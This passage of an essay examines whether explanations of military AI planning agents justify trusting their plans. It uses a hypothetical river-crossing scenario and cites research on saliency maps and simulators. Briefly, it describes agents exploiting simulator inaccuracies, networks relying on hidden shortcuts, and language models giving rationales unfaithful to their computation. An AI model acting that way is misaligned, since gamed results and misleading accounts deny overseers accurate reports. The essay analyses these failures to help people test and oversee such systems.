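| Bridge, if the reserve ignores the feint | 30% |
| Ford | 60% |

The simulated reserve falls for the feint in five of six runs, so the bridge plan succeeds in 5/6 × 90% + 1/6 × 30% = 80% of runs.

Suppose the agent chose the bridge because it predicted that the feint would hold the tanks at the ford, and an explanation tool reports exactly that. The explanation is faithful even if the prediction is wrong. If the real enemy would fall for the feint only one time in five, the plan would succeed 42% of the time and the staff's plan would be better.

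Now suppose the real enemy behaves as the simulated one does, so the plan is sound. Suppose also that a fuel convoy always parked beside the tanks in training, and the network learned to send the main force away from the convoy regardless of where the tanks were. A saliency map that highlights the tanks would then be a false explanation of a good plan. Believing it would do no harm this time, but it would later, when the convoy and the tanks were in different places and the commander expected the agent to respond to the tanks.

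### Four questions for the staff

A staff officer might start by asking what the plan relies on. A saliency map or a counterfactual state could suggest an answer, which an experimenter could check by moving the tanks to the north and leaving the convoy by the ford. If the agent still sends the main force over the bridge and into the tanks, its choice depended on where the convoy was.

The plan relies on facts the agent may never have observed. If the simulator lets any vehicle cross any bridge, the network needs no input for how much weight a bridge can bear. Without that input, a saliency map could not highlight the weight limit, yet the attack would fail if the bridge collapsed under the first tank. Someone has to list the simulator's assumptions and ask an engineer whether the bridge can carry the tanks.

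The officer should also ask what happens if an assumption fails. A tool like CAMEL might report that the agent would have preferred the ford if the tanks had been in the north. This describes when the agent would choose differently, but the officer needs to know when the plan would fail. The officer can test this directly by making the simulated enemy ignore the feint, which lowers the plan's success rate to the 30% in the table. If *p* is the chance that the reserve falls for the feint, the bridge plan succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.6*p*, and it beats the ford only when *p* is above 0.5. An intelligence officer may be able to judge whether *p* is that high without knowing anything about neural networks.

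Failed assumptions can greatly lower an agent's success rate. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, 2025) describes an agent that succeeded only 55% of the time. Adding wind to its training raised the rate to 95%. Such a fix works only for the conditions that someone thinks to vary. It also produces a new agent, which may recommend a different plan and need its own tests.

To learn why the plan beats the alternative, the officer could look at reward bars or another contrastive explanation. The explanation might show that the agent expected to lose 12 fewer vehicles by taking the bridge. The officer could check that number by simulating both plans repeatedly.

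However, the staff's plan may be a weak alternative. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) compared AI with conventional optimisation for planning a route through enemy air defences. They write that AI typically does worse but can respond better when threats change. The comparison should therefore include an optimiser's plan, and probably the option of waiting a day.

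The hardest question is what the reward left out. If the designers decomposed the reward, the officer can see its components, such as capturing the town, friendly vehicles lost and enemy vehicles destroyed. Civilians and the state of the bridge afterwards aren't on the list, but the officer has to notice this unaided, because nothing in the network refers to them. An experimenter could have the simulator record such outcomes. The records might show that the bridge is destroyed in 40% of the victories, so that two battalions often end the day with no supply route. The designers could then add a reward for keeping the bridge intact, retrain the agent and see whether it still recommends the same plan. If the simulator contains no civilians, it can't record harm to them, and people have to judge that risk by other means.

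Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained agents on simplified missions against air defences. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, they warn that reward functions can drastically change an agent's behaviour, often unexpectedly. Scholl and colleagues add that people who don't know mission planning may not recognise undesirable behaviour, and so can't design a reward that prevents it.

Most of these tests would be the same if a staff officer had written the plan. Only the convoy test is about the network. An explanation can still help by pointing to an assumption worth checking, such as how the enemy will react to the feint, but only the check gives the commander a reason to accept the plan.

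### From Atari to a battle plan

An explanation that nobody has tested may give a commander little reason to trust an agent's plan. The published evidence comes mostly from games. Researchers had tested few of the saliency claims that Atrey and colleagues surveyed, and three typical claims failed when the games changed. Pong agents that seemed to track the ball depended on the opponent's paddle.

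Those experiments did not involve a military planner, so extending their findings to one is an inference, based on three differences between the agents. One is scale. DARPA's *SCEPTER* programme is developing software to search for courses of action in scenarios with up to 10,000 agents. With more objects in a scenario, more of them will move together, as the tanks and the convoy did, so more explanations will fit the same behaviour.

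Planning agents also act over longer periods. The benefit of a move at dawn may come at dusk, after hundreds of other decisions. If a saliency map highlights a bridge, the bridge may matter for the attack or for tomorrow's supplies, and a viewer is less likely to guess which than in a game with a paddle and a ball.

The third difference is that a military opponent can adapt. The opponent in Pong always follows the ball, but an enemy who discovered that the agent avoids fuel convoys could park one by the bridge on purpose. A wrong explanation is then more dangerous, because it hides a weakness that the enemy is trying to find. *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy*, from the US defence information centre DSIAC, notes that military systems face far more unknowns than commercial ones in controlled environments, and that adversaries are hard to model.

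If these differences matter, an untested explanation of a planning agent deserves no more trust than an untested explanation of an Atari agent, and probably less. Such an explanation could still be true, but it gives a commander little reason to accept the plan.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sorts military AI by what it does, such as processing intelligence, nominating targets or controlling weapons, and argues that criticisms of one type of system do not always apply to another. This is a reason for caution in applying criticisms of Atari agents to planners, which are a different type of system. A failure rate for Atari agents could not be applied to planners, and the Atari case studies never established one.

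The conclusion does not require knowing how often explanations fail, however. The Atari experiments show that a convincing explanation can be wrong about an agent simple enough for researchers to examine closely, so someone who wants to rely on an explanation of a more complicated agent needs evidence that it is right. The conclusion would still hold if the Atari results turned out to be irrelevant, because even a faithful explanation does not establish whether the plan is sound.

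### Planners that don't read pixels

Some problems with saliency maps arise because altering pixels can produce screens that the game would never show. Planning agents often take structured data as input instead, such as the position and strength of each unit, and an experimenter can change one entry without altering the others.

Harradon, Golan and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods*, describe an agent that works in a specially designed language of actions and observations, which greatly reduces the number of options it has to consider. They applied the agent to a version of StarCraft II extended with sea and undersea forces, and report that people can interpret the resulting record of a course of action.

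Structured data removes one source of error, but an agent can still rely on shortcuts. The small Pong network that read six numbers instead of pixels also relied on the opponent's paddle. Changing one entry can also create a battle that could hardly occur, for example if an experimenter sets the number of tanks at the ford to zero but leaves their fuel convoy and radio traffic in place.

A readable record of a plan is also useful because it shows what each unit will do and when, so a staff officer can look for a step that won't work. It doesn't show why the network preferred those steps, but it may well be more useful than a saliency map for deciding whether to carry out the plan.

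### Testing the plan in the simulator

Anyone who trains an agent in a simulator can also use the simulator to test explanations of the agent, as with the tanks and the convoy. Most uses of AI lack this advantage. Atrey and colleagues note that their two Atari games were deterministic, which made the agent's choices more stable to interpret. Battle simulators often include chance, so testing takes more work because an experimenter has to repeat each test many times.

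Surrogate models, which are fast approximations of simulators, make it practical to simulate a battle many times. Harradon and colleagues report running one about 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a ten-hour battle takes 3.6 seconds, and 1,000 repetitions take an hour instead of more than a year.

Being able to test an explanation is no evidence that it would pass. The Atari researchers had emulators in which they could test their explanations, but they rarely did. A commander who hears that an explanation is testable should ask who tested it and what happened.

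The more serious challenge to explanation is that commanders may not need it, because they can judge a plan by its simulated results. DARPA describes a version of this approach for SCEPTER, which searches simplified models at 10,000 to 100,000 times real time and then validates a few of the best plans in high-fidelity simulators and by human review. For a single plan, the argument is largely right. The river crossing's 80% and the break-even point of 0.5 both came from running the plan, without examining the network.

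A simulator's errors carry over into its results. If the simulated enemy is too easily fooled, the bridge plan will look good in every batch of runs, and more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Games don't have this problem, because an Atari emulator is the game and a Go program practises under the rules of the match, whereas the rules of a battle simulator include somebody's estimate of how an enemy behaves.

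Searching for the best plan makes the errors worse because it favors plans whose scores are too high. Suppose that 1,000 plans would each succeed 60% of the time in reality, and that the simulator's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best-looking plan will typically appear to succeed about 76% of the time because its estimate has the largest upward error. Real plans differ in quality, so the chosen plan will often be better than average, but its score will still tend to be too high.

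Training an agent is such a search. The Brief's *How to train simulators that don't fool reinforcement learning agents* (2026) summarises work by Dann, Mansour and Mohri on agents that learn in a simulator. The agents exploit tiny inaccuracies in the simulator, and their policies then fail in reality. The researchers propose training the simulator against a policy that looks for its errors, so that the simulator becomes accurate where policies would gain most from a mistake. In their experiments, agents trained only in such simulators matched real-world performance.

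A military would probably struggle to correct a simulator of war in the same way, because it would need real outcomes to compare the simulator with. Zhang and colleagues point out that pilots have flown very few real missions against air defences, and that virtually all succeeded. Such a record contains little information about what makes a mission fail.

A second simulator helps if it makes different mistakes. A high-fidelity simulator may reveal that the bridge can't carry tanks, but it won't reveal that the first simulator's enemy is too gullible if both use the same rule for enemy behaviour. Simplified models raise a similar problem. DARPA (2025) told bidders on a project for a course-of-action engine that it would score such models against the data sets or simulations that produced them. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still reproduce every error in the original simulation.

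In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) propose basing trust on agreement among several independently developed AI systems, because they expect the best AI strategies to be the hardest for people to understand. If the systems disagree, people investigate. This check requires neither an explanation nor a simulator. Hill teaches at the US Army War College and Blair is an Army officer, and they model the check on artillery, where crews fire only when separate calculations of the aim match.

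This would catch errors peculiar to one system, such as a habit of avoiding fuel convoys. But if all the systems trained in simulators with the same gullible enemy, they would all recommend the feint. Hill and Blair suggest using different algorithms or training data, but to catch this error, the data would have to include a different account of the enemy. They also compare disagreement between systems to the way gunners correct their aim after a miss. But gunners measure the miss from the target, while disagreement between two AI systems doesn't show how far either is from the truth.

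Explanations are more useful when human reviewers can supply knowledge that the simulator lacks. An officer who knows that this enemy commander never moves the reserve without orders can reject the assumption about the feint, but only after learning that the plan depends on it.

### What commanders do with an explanation

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, doubts that explanations help the people who use a system in battle. Wood thinks they mainly help designers and troubleshooters, while users who have seen a system perform well may come to treat its explanations as "something akin to justifications". In an example Wood takes from Rudin, an image classifier's heat maps for a picture of a dog look almost the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", though anyone who saw only the husky map would find it reassuring.

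Wood also argues that a short explanation leaves out the subtle factors that can cause a mistake, while a full one takes too long to read in combat. Wood would rather have people train with a particular system until they can predict what it will do. The argument is mainly about weapons, and it is weaker for plans that a staff has days to study. Relying on training also assumes that the system will face situations like those in training, which an adaptive enemy will try to prevent.

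*I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) responds to demands for explanation by arguing that people can't explain themselves either. In one experiment, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a detergent, but none mentioned the words when explaining why. In another, experimenters asked people to justify choosing a photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed the switch only 25% of the time, and otherwise gave reasons without difficulty.

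This is a fair warning against holding agents to a standard that commanders don't meet, but it doesn't make an agent's explanation better support for a plan. It suggests that a commander's explanation is weak support too. Staffs have other reasons to accept a commander's plan, such as past results and the chance to question its assumptions. Kovite hopes that explainable AI, if done correctly, would avoid these human failings, but the methods tested on game agents so far have often shared them.

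Explanations affect whether soldiers accept a system's advice. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a system that supports targeting decisions. The researchers found strong evidence that participants were reluctant to follow its advice, especially when doing so risked high collateral damage, contrary to the common worry that soldiers will follow such advice too readily. Adding explanations reduced this reluctance and led to more thoughtful evaluation. As with trust, less reluctance is an improvement only when the recommendation is good.

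Australian defence-funded research offers better evidence of a benefit. The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* describes experiments in which people working with an AI planning agent did better on a resource allocation task, and trusted the agent more, when they received explanations. The improved performance shows that explanations can help people use a planner, although average performance could rise even if people missed its worst plans.

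People may have little time to look for bad plans. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure, and that these systems shape the options before a person sees them. In the river crossing, an agent that offers three ways of using the bridge gives the commander a choice but leaves out the ford and the option of waiting. An explanation of why one bridge plan beat the other two would not reveal those omitted options.

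Language models now draft courses of action as well, including COA-GPT, which Gallitelli (2025) includes in an article on AI in military planning. The reasons a model generates for its plan may also be unfaithful. Hill and Blair warn that a plausible rationale may bear little resemblance to the computation that produced the recommendation.

All of these checks would be harder to apply to systems that keep changing their tactics. DARPA wants DISCORD's engine to adapt continuously to battlefield conditions. A staff could spend a day testing the river crossing, but it couldn't do the same for a new plan every few minutes. The commander would then be approving the agent's policy, including plans it hasn't yet made, and would need to know how it behaves across many situations. A faithful explanation matters more in that case, because an agent that avoids fuel convoys will do so again. A record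 of failures also matters more. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends continuous testing and documenting both system flaws and users' mistakes, as the armed services already report accidents.
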